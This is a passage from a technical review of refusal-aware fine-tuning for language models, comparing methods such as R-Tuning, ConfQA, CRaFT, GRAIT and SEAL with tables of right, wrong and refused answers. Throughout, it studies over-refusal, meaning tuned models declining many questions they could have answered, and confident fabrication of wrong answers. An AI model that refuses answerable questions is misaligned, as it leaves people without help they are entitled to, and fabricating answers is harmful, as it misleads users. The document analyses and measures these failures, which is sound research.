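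| Yang, "Multisample" | Each sample has its own label | "Gimli" three times and a refusal seven times |
| Cheng | Known if 10 of 10 are right | A refusal |
| *ConfQA* | One answer, right or wrong | "Gimli" or a refusal |

With a single sampled answer, the question would count as known 30% of the time. Multisample avoids the choice between known and unknown, because its loss is lowest when the model answers with probability 0.3 and refuses with probability 0.7. At temperature 0 such a model refuses, so Multisample acts roughly like a threshold of one half, compared with one tenth for Absolute.

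### Keeping the reference answer or replacing it

R-Tuning keeps the reference answer even when the model got the question wrong. The training text gives the question and the correct answer, asks whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its internal knowledge, and ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Zhang and colleagues kept the correct answers so as not to waste them, but the loss therefore still trains the model to produce facts it may not know, which refusal-aware tuning was meant to avoid.

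They also tested a variant that replaces the answer to an unknown question with one of 16 expressions of uncertainty. They fine-tuned three early open models this way on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, then recorded which test questions each tuned model answered. The table shows the original model's accuracy on all the questions and on those its tuned version answered. If the refusals were random, the last two columns would match.

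| Test | Model | Share answered | Original accuracy, all questions | Original accuracy, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.7% | 36.2% | 71.5% |
| ParaRel | LLaMA 7B | 44.1% | 37.8% | 72.2% |
| ParaRel | LLaMA 13B | 44.0% | 41.5% | 78.5% |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA 3B | 5.8% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| MMLU | LLaMA 7B | 9.6% | 26.8% | 41.2% |
| MMLU | LLaMA 13B | 42.5% | 41.4% | 55.5% |

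On ParaRel, all three models clearly chose questions they could answer. On MMLU, the smallest model did no better than refusing at random. This is unsurprising because its accuracy on the four-option questions was at the level of guessing, so there was little knowledge to detect. The 7B model beat random refusal, but it answered so few questions that it kept only about 15% of the ones it had originally got right.

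The ParaRel result looks less favourable when compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on every reference answer raised the 13B model's accuracy from 41.5% to 66.5%. The refusing version declined 56% of the questions and was right on 87% of the rest, or 38% of all questions. Its refusals were still selective, since the ordinary fine-tuned model would have got 29% of all questions right if it had declined the same share at random. But the ordinary model must have got at least 40% of the declined questions right. The refusal labels were based on what the model could answer before training, and training changed what it could answer.

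For the main version of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues report average precision, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. On the subjects used in training, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by less than one point in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, the 13B model on MMLU, it scored 68.9 against 51.9. On subjects left out of training, R-Tuning scored higher in four comparisons and lower in two, with differences from −3.5 to +13.2 points. Average precision is calculated from a ranking of all the answers and involves no refusal rate, so there is no random-refusal baseline for these scores.

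Labelling by entropy worked at least as well as comparing one answer with the reference, giving higher average precision in eight of twelve comparisons. In all twelve, it also beat ordinary fine-tuning followed by sampling ten answers per test question, which takes far more computation. Part of that advantage came from more accurate answers, which also raise average precision.

On three sets of unanswerable questions, models trained with R-Tuning refused 87% to 99% of the time, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused 1% to 35% of the time. One question is about the typical lifespan in the wild of a "Leogoteo", a creature that does not exist. The sets contain no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The results therefore show that R-Tuning makes models refuse more often, but not whether they refuse selectively.

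### Putting the correctness rate into the target

A known-or-unknown label doesn't distinguish a question the model gets right once in ten tries from one it always gets right. Yang and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep more information about how often the model is right. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B chat on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA. In the Confidence versions, the answer begins with either a number ("I'm about 90% confident") or a phrase, both based on the correctness rate. For the dwarf question, the phrase expresses incomplete certainty.

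Their honesty score is based on the shares of originally wrong and originally right questions that a trained model now refuses, which would be about equal if it refused at random. The two shares also help to distinguish a model that is better at telling these questions apart from one that is only more cautious. Suppose the model's doubt scores for the originally right and originally wrong questions form two bell curves of the same width, and it refuses questions that score above a cut-off. The two refusal rates then determine how far apart the curves are. Absolute refused 47.7% of the wrong questions and 9.9% of the right ones, so its cut-off is 0.06 standard deviations above the centre of the wrong-question curve and 1.29 above the centre of the right-question curve. The centres are therefore about 1.2 standard deviations apart. Random refusal gives a distance of 0, and moving the cut-off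 doesn't change the distance. The table applies this calculation to the published rates for TriviaQA and unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, which the models had not trained on.

| Version | TriviaQA: wrong refused | Right refused | Distance | Natural Questions: wrong refused | Right refused | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 0.7 | 19.8% | 5.0% | 0.8 |
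| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 1.2 | 31.0% | 9.8% | 0.8 |
| Confidence as a number | 61.1% | 12.4% | 1.4 | 47.3% | 12.2% | 1.1 |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 1.5 | 51.1% | 13.6% | 1.1 |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.5 | 64.7% | 24.4% | 1.1 |

Every version did much better than random refusal. The ones that used the correctness rate also sorted questions better than Absolute. On Natural Questions, Absolute refused more than the untrained model with a prompt that allowed refusal, but sorted no better. Multisample had the highest honesty score, but the distances suggest that it refused more than the Confidence versions without sorting any better. The bell curves are an approximation, so small differences in distance mean little.

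The version that expresses confidence in words refused 10.7% of the questions that the original model had got right, or nearly 8% of all questions, yet its accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 73.3%. This small drop is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues count a response as accurate if it contains the right answer, even alongside an expression of ignorance, and because some previously wrong answers became right. They did not test whether the stated confidence was calibrated, so answers this model labels "90% confident" may not be right 90% of the time.

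Two further tests used questions chosen to be clearly unknown or clearly known. The unknown ones asked who wrote particular scientific papers from 2023, and the known ones were simple questions the model had written itself. The version with confidence as a number refused 87% of the unknown questions and 5% of the known ones, while Absolute refused 34% and 8%. These results are encouraging, but the two sets look so different that a model could separate them by subject. Training did not noticeably harm other abilities. On requests such as summaries and creative writing, GPT-4 rated the original model's helpfulness at 8.62 out of 10 and the two trained versions tested at 8.61 and 8.56.

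### Requiring ten right answers out of ten

Cheng and colleagues used the strictest rule, training the model to answer a question only if all ten of its sampled answers were right. They sampled the answers from Llama 2 7B chat at temperature 1 on TriviaQA questions, and a program checked whether each response contained the reference answer. If all ten did, the training target was one of those responses, which could not introduce a new fact because the model had written it. For every other question, the target was a fixed refusal.

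On 11,313 test questions, of which the same rule labelled 45.05% known, supervised fine-tuning gave these results:

| | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 28.57% |
| Wrong answers | 6.00% |
| Refused, labelled known | 19.24% |
| Refused, labelled unknown | 46.19% |

The tuned model refused 65% of the questions, and it was clearly not choosing them at random. It refused 84% of the unknown questions and 43% of the known ones, whereas random refusal would have given 65% for both groups. When it answered, it was right 83% of the time. Random refusal could produce that accuracy only if the original model had been right on 83% of all questions, and even the larger 13B version scored only 74% on TriviaQA in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

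The fine-tuned model also lost more correct answers than the 19 points of refused known questions suggest. A question the original model gets right nine times in ten will usually fail the ten-out-of-ten rule and be labelled unknown, and the truthful rate counts every refusal of a question with that label as a success. If the original model would have got 65% of the test questions right with greedy decoding, then the share answered correctly would have fallen by 36 points after fine-tuning.

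The truthful rate rose from 74.75% for the 7B model to 80.55% for Llama 2 70B. The larger model knew more answers, and right answers raise the rate directly, so the increase does not establish Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that larger models distinguish better between what they know and what they don't. During the 70B training, they noticed that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss tended to refuse many known questions, so they used the last checkpoint instead. A low loss on the training targets is evidently a poor guide to how useful the model will be.

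### Training on pairs of responses

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on what to write but not on the fact that refusing a known question is a mistake, which preference optimisation can teach. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on half the data, then sampled its responses to the other half and arranged them in pairs. They marked a right answer as preferred over a refusal for known questions, and a refusal as preferred over a wrong answer for unknown ones.

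Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs without a reward model. If y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β was 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. Cheng and colleagues added the ordinary fine-tuning loss with a weight of 0.01, because with DPO alone the model sometimes garbled the fixed refusal.

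They also trained a reward model on the pairs and used it in two ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, trained the model to produce high-scoring responses. Best-of-ten drew ten responses to each test question and kept the highest-scoring one.

| Version | TriviaQA: right answers | Refused, labelled unknown | Natural Questions: right answers | Refused, labelled unknown |
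|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 37.4% | 29.6% | 19.8% | 41.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 15.9% | 54.0% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 20.9% | 45.6% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 23.1% | 42.1% |
| Best-of-ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 20.6% | 47.4% |
| Refusing everything | 0% | 55.0% | 0% | 75.4% |

On TriviaQA, DPO's rate of right answers was almost 11 points higher than supervised fine-tuning's, but its refusal rate on questions labelled unknown was about 8 points lower. DPO may have sorted known from unknown questions better, or it may only have been less cautious. Compared with prompting, DPO and best-of-ten both gave more right answers and declined more of the unknown questions, on both datasets. Making the prompted model more or less cautious could not produce both improvements. However, best-of-ten has to generate ten responses to every question a user asks.

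On Natural Questions, the preference-trained versions gave more right answers than the supervised fine-tuned version but had lower truthful rates, because the measure is biased towards refusal. A model that refused every question in this dataset would score 75.4%, higher than any of the trained models.

Cheng and colleagues also trained one model whose caution a user can adjust without retraining. They combined the datasets from ten thresholds with one that consisted only of refusals, and put a confidence level between 0 and 1 before each question, with lower levels for stricter thresholds. At the strictest setting tested, the model answered 27.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly and declined 48.6% as unknown, close to the results of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

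### Labels from another model

If refusal-aware tuning teaches a model about its own knowledge, labels based on a different model's knowledge should work badly. Cheng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on labels that described what Mistral 7B or Baichuan2 7B could answer.

| Source of labels | Right | Wrong | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
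| Llama 2 itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 43% | 84% |
| Mistral | 18.4% | 3.3% | 61% | 92% |
| Baichuan2 | 8.9% | 1.7% | 81% | 97% |

The last two columns are shares of the questions that Llama 2's own labels mark as known or unknown. Training on labels borrowed from other models made Llama 2 refuse too often, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the data must be specific to the model. But the borrowed datasets also contained many more refusals, which could explain the excess even if the models knew the same things.

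By the same calculation with two bell curves, known and unknown questions are 1.18 standard deviations apart with Llama's own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan2's. Llama therefore learned to sort its own questions almost as well from Mistral's labels as from its own, and most of the damage came from a stricter cut-off. This fits the earlier evidence from Kadavath, Kapoor and their colleagues that trained judges learn a good deal about which questions are hard for any model. A cleaner experiment would give every dataset the same share of refusals.

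### Meta's versions

Meta also used refusal-aware data to train Llama 3, a widely used family of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a step that builds questions from passages of the pretraining text. Llama 3 answers each question several times, and a judge checks the answers against the passage. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Meta adds a refusal for that question to the training data. This rule is almost the reverse of the one Cheng and colleagues chose, since a question with three right answers out of ten would probably get no refusal. Meta gives no separate results for this step, so we don't know how it affects fabrication or how it compares with random refusal.

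These methods give each question a single label, which suits short answers. For longer answers, Becker and colleagues label every claim separately. Another model writes five questions about a claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. A rewriting model then deletes the unknown claims, and refuses if too little is left.

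*ConfQA* returned to short questions in June 2025 with a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers generated 3,000 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, split equally among popular, moderately popular and obscure subjects. The 70B model answered each question once, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B graded the answers. The 70B model was then trained to give the reference answer to questions it had got right and to say it was unsure about those it had got wrong. Every training prompt also told the model to answer only if it was confident. About 100 training steps gave the best results, and longer training led to overfitting.

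The researchers also retrained Llama with R-Tuning and with a milder form of Cheng and colleagues' method that required four consistent answers out of five. The table shows the results with the cautious prompt on DBpedia, OpenAI's SimpleQA and CRAG, which includes questions requiring reasoning. The last column gives what the share of right answers would have been if each version had dropped the untrained model's answers at random.

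| Test | Version | Right | Wrong | Refused | Right under random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | Untrained | 47.0% | 26.2% | 26.8% | – |
| | *ConfQA* | 31.5% | 5.2% | 63.3% | 23.6% |
| | Four out of five | 17.0% | 1.5% | 81.5% | 11.9% |
| | R-Tuning | 24.5% | 7.7% | 67.8% | 20.7% |
| SimpleQA | Untrained | 16.8% | 35.2% | 48.0% | – |
| | *ConfQA* | 4.9% | 2.1% | 93.1% | 2.3% |
| | Four out of five | 0.6% | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.3% |
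| | R-Tuning | 3.7% | 13.0% | 83.3% | 5.4% |
| CRAG | Untrained | 57.5% | 20.2% | 22.3% | – |
| | *ConfQA* | 39.4% | 4.4% | 56.2% | 32.4% |
| | Four out of five | 20.7% | 1.1% | 78.2% | 16.1% |
| | R-Tuning | 31.6% | 13.4% | 55.0% | 33.3% |

*ConfQA* beat random refusal on all three tests, and its training questions all came from DBpedia. R-Tuning did worse than random refusal on SimpleQA and about as well on CRAG. The researchers suspect that R-Tuning confused the model by including correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Training Llama on the reference answer to every question had results that support this suspicion. Without the cautious prompt, this training cut Llama's refusals on SimpleQA from 44.1% to 2.7%, raised its wrong answers from 35.9% to 78.5%, and slightly lowered its right answers.

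Much of the headline improvement still comes from refusing more questions. On SimpleQA, the net score (right minus wrong) rose from −18.4 to 2.8 points. Refusing 93% of the questions at random would have achieved three quarters of that gain, raising the score to about −2.5. The model also lost more than two thirds of its right answers.

Before training, the cautious prompt barely reduced Llama's wrong answers on SimpleQA, from 35.9% to 35.2%, and it lowered right answers from 20.0% to 16.8%, which is worse than refusing at random. After *ConfQA* training, adding the same prompt lowered wrong answers from 26.8% to 2.1%. Developers can therefore use the trained model with or without the prompt. Without it, the model still answered 17.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly but often fabricated answers.

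Over-refusal does less harm when a refusal starts a search instead of ending the conversation. One system answered directly when the *ConfQA* model was confident and used search results otherwise. Its accuracy on CRAG was 62.3%, compared with 61.1% for searching every time, and the median response time fell from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds. The system saved little time on SimpleQA because the model was rarely confident enough to answer directly.

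### A recent test with retrieved documents

*DeclineCraft* (October 2026) tested three models that others had fine-tuned to abstain, giving each model retrieved documents along with the questions. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the Qwen model it was fine-tuned from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Trust-Align's refusals of answerable questions were close to random. The original Qwen model answered 49.1% of all answerable questions correctly, and 43.2% of those Trust-Align refused. If Trust-Align had refused at random, these figures would be about equal, and if it had refused only questions Qwen got wrong, the second would be zero. The 7B version showed the same pattern, with 57.9% and 52.4%. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without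 improving it. The test measures how well the methods carry over to a new setting, not how well they work on the tasks their developers designed them for.

How best to label the training data remains an open question. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models can become too cautious or too ready to fabricate, and it bases its training data on the model's internal beliefs instead of on whether the model's answers are correct.

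## Why refusal tuning suppresses correct answers

Refusal-aware tuning usually makes a model decline many questions it could have answered, as it did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues, who proposed the Truthful Helpfulness Score, argue that the training labels cause this, because tuning gives opposite labels to questions the model represents similarly, and some labels become wrong as the model's knowledge changes during training. Their method, CRaFT, removes both kinds of example from the training data. It usually scores better than plain refusal tuning, but mostly because the model gives fewer wrong answers, and it rarely recovers the correct answers that plain tuning suppresses.

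### Similar questions with opposite labels

Suppose a model always names a country's most famous city as its capital. It correctly answers "Cairo" for Egypt and incorrectly answers "Istanbul" for Turkey. The two questions probably look similar inside the network, and the model is equally confident in both answers, but refusal-aware tuning trains it to answer the first and decline the second. It can memorise these two cases, but that doesn't help it decide whether to answer for other countries. If it becomes more likely to decline questions about capitals in general, it will also decline some it would have answered correctly.

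Zhu and colleagues measured how often such conflicts occur in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each question with the target "I don't know", they found the question labelled as known whose last hidden state was most similar, and counted a conflict if the cosine similarity exceeded a high threshold, such as 0.97. Conflicts were common when the labels depended only on correctness. They became much rarer on MMLU, and somewhat rarer on TriviaQA, when the team kept only the known questions the model was most certain about and the unknown ones it was least certain about.

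Their mathematical explanation is that certainty changes smoothly with the hidden state, while correctness can change abruptly. This is imprecise because the probability of the right answer also changes smoothly, and only its rank can change abruptly. A simpler reason is that correctness, unlike certainty, depends on the world as well as the model, so nothing in the model's state has to distinguish Cairo from Istanbul.

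### Labels that go stale

Developers choose which questions get the target "I don't know" before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. Training may therefore teach the model to decline a question that it has become able to answer.

To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues ran a short "rehearsal", fine-tuning Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered correctly with near certainty. On MMLU, where they measured correctness as the probability of the right letter, 3,571 (69%) of the 5,175 questions that started below 0.5 improved. On TriviaQA, where they counted right answers among ten samples, only 12% to 23% of such questions improved, depending on the size of the rehearsal.

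The 69% probably overstates the problem, because it counts any rise, even from 0.10 to 0.11. Of the 8,867 MMLU questions that started at 0.5 or above, only 1,169 (13%) rose, although some had almost no room to rise. This is roughly what would happen if the rehearsal just made the model less sure of its answers, raising low probabilities and lowering high ones. Ordinary fine-tuning increased accuracy on a separate set of MMLU questions by less than three points, so most of the failed questions probably did not become answerable.

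### How CRaFT chooses its examples

1. The model answers every training question, and the developer scores its correctness and certainty. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten samples. For multiple-choice questions, it depends on how far the model concentrates its probability on one letter.
2. The developer puts a copy of the model through the rehearsal and scores its correctness again.
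3. Questions below the known threshold leave the dataset if their correctness rose.
4. Among the remaining questions, the developer keeps the known ones with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest. The unknown ones get the target "I don't know".
5. The original model, not the rehearsed copy, trains on these examples.

With a threshold of 0.5, five invented questions might fare as follows.

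| Correctness before | Correctness after rehearsal | Certainty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Kept with its answer |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | Dropped as too uncertain |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Dropped as improving |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | Kept with "I don't know" |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.90 | Dropped as too certain |

The last row is a confident error, like Istanbul. Dropping it avoids a conflict, but then the model isn't trained to decline the errors that agreement between samples doesn't detect. The published algorithm also drops unknown questions whose correctness stays the same. Taken literally, this rule would exclude every open question that the model got wrong in all ten samples, because its correctness cannot fall any further.

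### Results on open questions

Zhu and colleagues trained the models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested them on other TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions, which they had left out of training. The prompt-only version is the original model, instructed to say "I don't know" when it does not know. The "Precision" columns give the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Model | Version | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Precision | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Precision |
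|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 66.8% | 33.2% | 67% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 40% |
| | Prompt only | 53.9% | 20.8% | 72% | 31.1% | 38.6% | 45% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0% | 38.1% | 59% | 21.0% | 48.5% | 30% |
| | Plain refusal tuning | 45.4% | 13.2% | 77% | 17.2% | 25.6% | 40% |
| | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 80% | 19.0% | 27.5% | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 54.0% | 46.0% | 54% | 29.3% | 70.7% | 29% |
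| | Prompt only | 37.0% | 21.7% | 63% | 20.8% | 38.6% | 35% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.6% | 44.5% | 52% | 18.3% | 50.2% | 27% |
| | Plain refusal tuning | 41.3% | 18.3% | 69% | 16.2% | 27.6% | 37% |
| | CRaFT | 38.5% | 12.9% | 75% | 15.8% | 22.4% | 41% |

On TriviaQA, plain refusal tuning made Llama 3 decline 41.4% of the questions. This removed 20.0 percentage points of wrong answers but also 21.4 points of right ones, or about one right answer for each error. Declining the same number of questions at random would have removed about two right answers for each error, leaving 39.1% of questions answered correctly and 19.5% incorrectly, so the model had learned something about which questions to refuse.

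On Natural Questions, the same model did no better than random refusal. It attempted fewer than half of the questions and got 40% of those right, the same share as before training. The prompt alone raised that share to 45% and kept far more correct answers.

This failure could mean that refusal tuning taught Llama 3 nothing useful about the new questions, or that training damaged its answers. Ordinary fine-tuning cut correct answers on Natural Questions from 40.3% to 21.0%, which suggests damage. If that fine-tuned model had declined more questions at random until it attempted as few as the refusal-tuned model, it would have answered about 13% of all questions correctly. The refusal-tuned model answered 17.2% correctly, so by this comparison it chose which questions to answer better than chance. But ordinary fine-tuning may do more damage than refusal tuning, because it also trains on facts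 the model does not know, which refusal tuning mostly avoids. Zhu and colleagues did not test the refusal-tuned model while requiring it to answer every question, which would separate the two explanations.

The results for Llama 2 are more favourable. On TriviaQA, plain refusal tuning removed more than two errors for each right answer it lost. On Natural Questions, it left 16.2% right, whereas random refusal would have left 12.8%, and precision was slightly higher than with the prompt alone. CRaFT improved precision further on both tests.

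### Does CRaFT reduce over-refusal?

The next table gives results for multiple-choice questions. The models were trained on 5,000 MMLU questions but not on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Version | MMLU: right | Wrong | ARC-Challenge: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 66.8% | 33.1% | 80.6% | 19.5% |
| | Prompt only | 50.0% | 17.0% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
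| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| | Plain refusal tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 79.4% | 16.2% |
| | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 74.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.8% | 53.9% | 46.0% |
| | Prompt only | 36.4% | 38.9% | 44.4% | 35.7% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.9% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| | Plain refusal tuning | 44.5% | 39.6% | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| | CRaFT | 43.9% | 36.4% | 54.7% | 35.9% |

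Training clearly beat prompting here. But CRaFT, which was meant to stop training from suppressing right answers, gave fewer of them than plain refusal tuning in seven of the eight comparisons across the two tables. It gained on the Truthful Helpfulness Score by giving fewer wrong answers, and that score can rise when a model just becomes more cautious.

The calculation with two bell curves, applied earlier to the results of Yang and colleagues, gives these approximate distances for Llama 3, in standard deviations:

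| Test | Prompt only | Plain refusal tuning | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| TriviaQA | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Natural Questions | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These figures are rough because they count every lost answer as a refusal, although training also changed some answers. They suggest that most of CRaFT's effect on Llama 3 came from a stricter cut-off. CRaFT's published MMLU score of 34.0 is also the best of four rehearsal sizes. The other three scored between 27.7 and 31.2, and plain refusal tuning scored 20.4.

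Zhu and colleagues also tested each half of the remedy separately. If stale labels were suppressing right answers, dropping only the improving questions should have brought those answers back. Instead, right answers fell slightly or moderately in all eight comparisons with plain refusal tuning, so the test provides no evidence that removing stale labels cures over-refusal. It does not show that stale labels are harmless either, because the number of refusal examples stayed fixed, and the other unknown questions that replaced the dropped ones may have taught refusal more strongly.

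Selecting by certainty alone recovered correct answers on all four tests with open questions. On TriviaQA, Llama 3's correct answers rose from 45.4% to 49.1%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 13.2% to 18.0%.

### Other possible causes

The mix of training examples may matter as much as the individual labels. Every refusal-tuned model in these experiments trained on four "I don't know" examples for each answer, although Llama 3's correctness rate was above 0.5 on about half of the original TriviaQA questions. If 70% of the questions with certain features are known in the original data, only about 35% are known after resampling to the 1:4 mix. A model that learned these proportions exactly would refuse such questions, and would answer only where at least 81% were known originally. The mix can therefore cause over-refusal even if every label is accurate and up to date. It does not determine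 the refusal rate on its own, since plain refusal tuning with the same mix made Llama 3 decline only 14.5% of MMLU questions.

Refusals for lack of knowledge may also draw on the same internal features as refusals of harmful requests. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one about something fictional or unsupported, one about something real but sensitive, and a harmless, answerable version of each. In each model, they measured the change in hidden states between a refused prompt and its answerable version. The changes for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy,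 but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy.

Because of this overlap, the order of training could matter. When Son and colleagues trained models on safety refusals and then applied CRaFT, the models answered substantially fewer knowledge questions correctly. Applying CRaFT first largely avoided this loss. The researchers took the internal measurements only on prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, so the measurements cover clear cases and not the borderline questions where over-refusal is most likely.

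Labelling single claims instead of whole questions does not remove the trade-off either. In tests by Becker and colleagues on false premises and invented concepts, the version of their model with the highest refusal rate caught the most unanswerable questions, but its refusals were the least likely to be justified.

### Choosing examples by their gradients

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, choose refusal examples by their expected effect on other questions. An example's gradient is a list of numbers showing how its loss changes with each weight. A small training step on example a lowers the loss on example b by about

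influence = learning rate × (gradient of a · gradient of b)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose the average gradient for saying "I don't know" is (3, 1) over the unknown questions and (3, −1) over the known ones. If we ignore the learning rate, a training example's influence on each group is the dot product of its gradient with the group's average gradient. An example with gradient (2, 0) has an influence of 6 on both groups, so it teaches the model to refuse known and unknown questions alike. An example with gradient (1, 2) has an influence of 5 on the unknown questions and only 1 on the known ones, so it mainly teaches the model to refuse the unknown ones.

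GRAIT keeps the unknown questions that most influence the model to refuse other unknown questions. During training, it gives more weight to those with a large difference between the two influences, like the second example. For known questions, it keeps those with the highest correctness. To reduce the computation, the researchers compute gradients only for the small matrices that LoRA adds, then compress those gradients.

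They used LoRA for every trained version. The Llama 3 results were:

| Version | MMLU: right | Wrong | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Natural Questions: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 50.0% | 17.0% | 53.9% | 20.8% | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Plain refusal tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 56.6% | 28.3% | 25.1% | 74.9% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 57.8% | 27.7% | 27.0% | 57.6% |
| GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 55.3% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 38.8% |

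On TriviaQA, plain refusal tuning now did no better than random refusal, which would have left 56.7% right. On Natural Questions, it declined no questions. GRAIT beat the prompt on both measures on TriviaQA and clearly beat random refusal, which would have left 49.2% right. But on Natural Questions, GRAIT left only 21.9% right, while random refusal would have left 24.5%.

GRAIT's advantage is clearest with Llama 2 on MMLU. It got almost as many questions right as CRaFT (43.5% and 43.9%) and reduced wrong answers from 36.4% to 27.1%. Its lead over CRaFT on TriviaQA depends on using LoRA. In the original CRaFT experiments, which trained all the weights on open questions, CRaFT had a higher Truthful Helpfulness Score on TriviaQA than GRAIT for both models.

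The choice of known questions was critical. When the researchers picked them at random and kept the rest of GRAIT unchanged, Llama 3 got 61.4% of MMLU right and 20.5% wrong, close to the results of plain refusal tuning. Removing the weighting had little effect, lowering right answers by less than a point and barely changing wrong ones. The importance of the known examples is hard to reconcile with the theory, which assumes that training on answers has almost no effect on refusals because the average gradients are nearly at right angles. It fits the idea of conflicting labels better, because the questions the model most clearly knows look least like the unknown ones.

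Zhu, Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal examples with the most influence on unknown questions tended to have the most influence on known ones, with a correlation of 0.886. They conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated. The correlation makes the trade-off plausible, but it describes small training steps on one dataset and does not prove that every method must have this trade-off.

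### Putting rejection into the loss

The labels in CRaFT and GRAIT still stay fixed once training begins. Huang and colleagues avoid this with SEAL, which adds a rejection token to the model's vocabulary and recalculates the target from the model's current predictions at every step. If the correct next token is not the most likely one, part of the target moves to the rejection token:

α = τ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most likely token))

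The cap τ is 0.5 in the main experiments. Suppose the training text reads "The first person to walk on the moon was", and the model gives "Yuri" a probability of 0.5 and "Neil" a probability of 0.1. Then α = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, so the target is 60% "Neil" and 40% rejection. If "Neil" becomes the most likely token later in training, α falls to zero. The loss for each token is

L = −(1 − α) log p(correct token) − α log p(rejection)

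plus a penalty, −log(1 − p(rejection)), whenever the model predicts the correct token. Without this penalty, all three models in the study became less accurate.

The target stays current as the model changes, but it does not separate facts learned in pretraining from facts the model memorised a few steps earlier. With a cap of 0.5, training also pushes the model at least halfway towards every answer it does not know.

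In the main experiments, SEAL generates several candidate answers at once and penalises those with a high rejection probability, rather than refusing to answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, including a version that uses SEAL's loss but decodes greedily like the other methods. The biography row gives the score for supported claims, and the other rows give accuracy.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on known examples only | SEAL's loss, greedy decoding | Full SEAL |
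|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 67.0% | 64.1% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Natural Questions | 37.3% | 35.7% | 38.3% | 36.9% | 39.5% |
| PopQA | 33.2% | 32.3% | 35.8% | 36.3% | 39.0% |
| SimpleQA | 9.2% | 8.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| Biographies | 33.1% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 27.4% | 29.8% |

SEAL reduces the damage from ordinary fine-tuning and beats the base model on three sets of short questions. But with greedy decoding, its loss does about as well as leaving out the unknown examples. These gains in accuracy involve no refusals, so they cannot come from greater caution.

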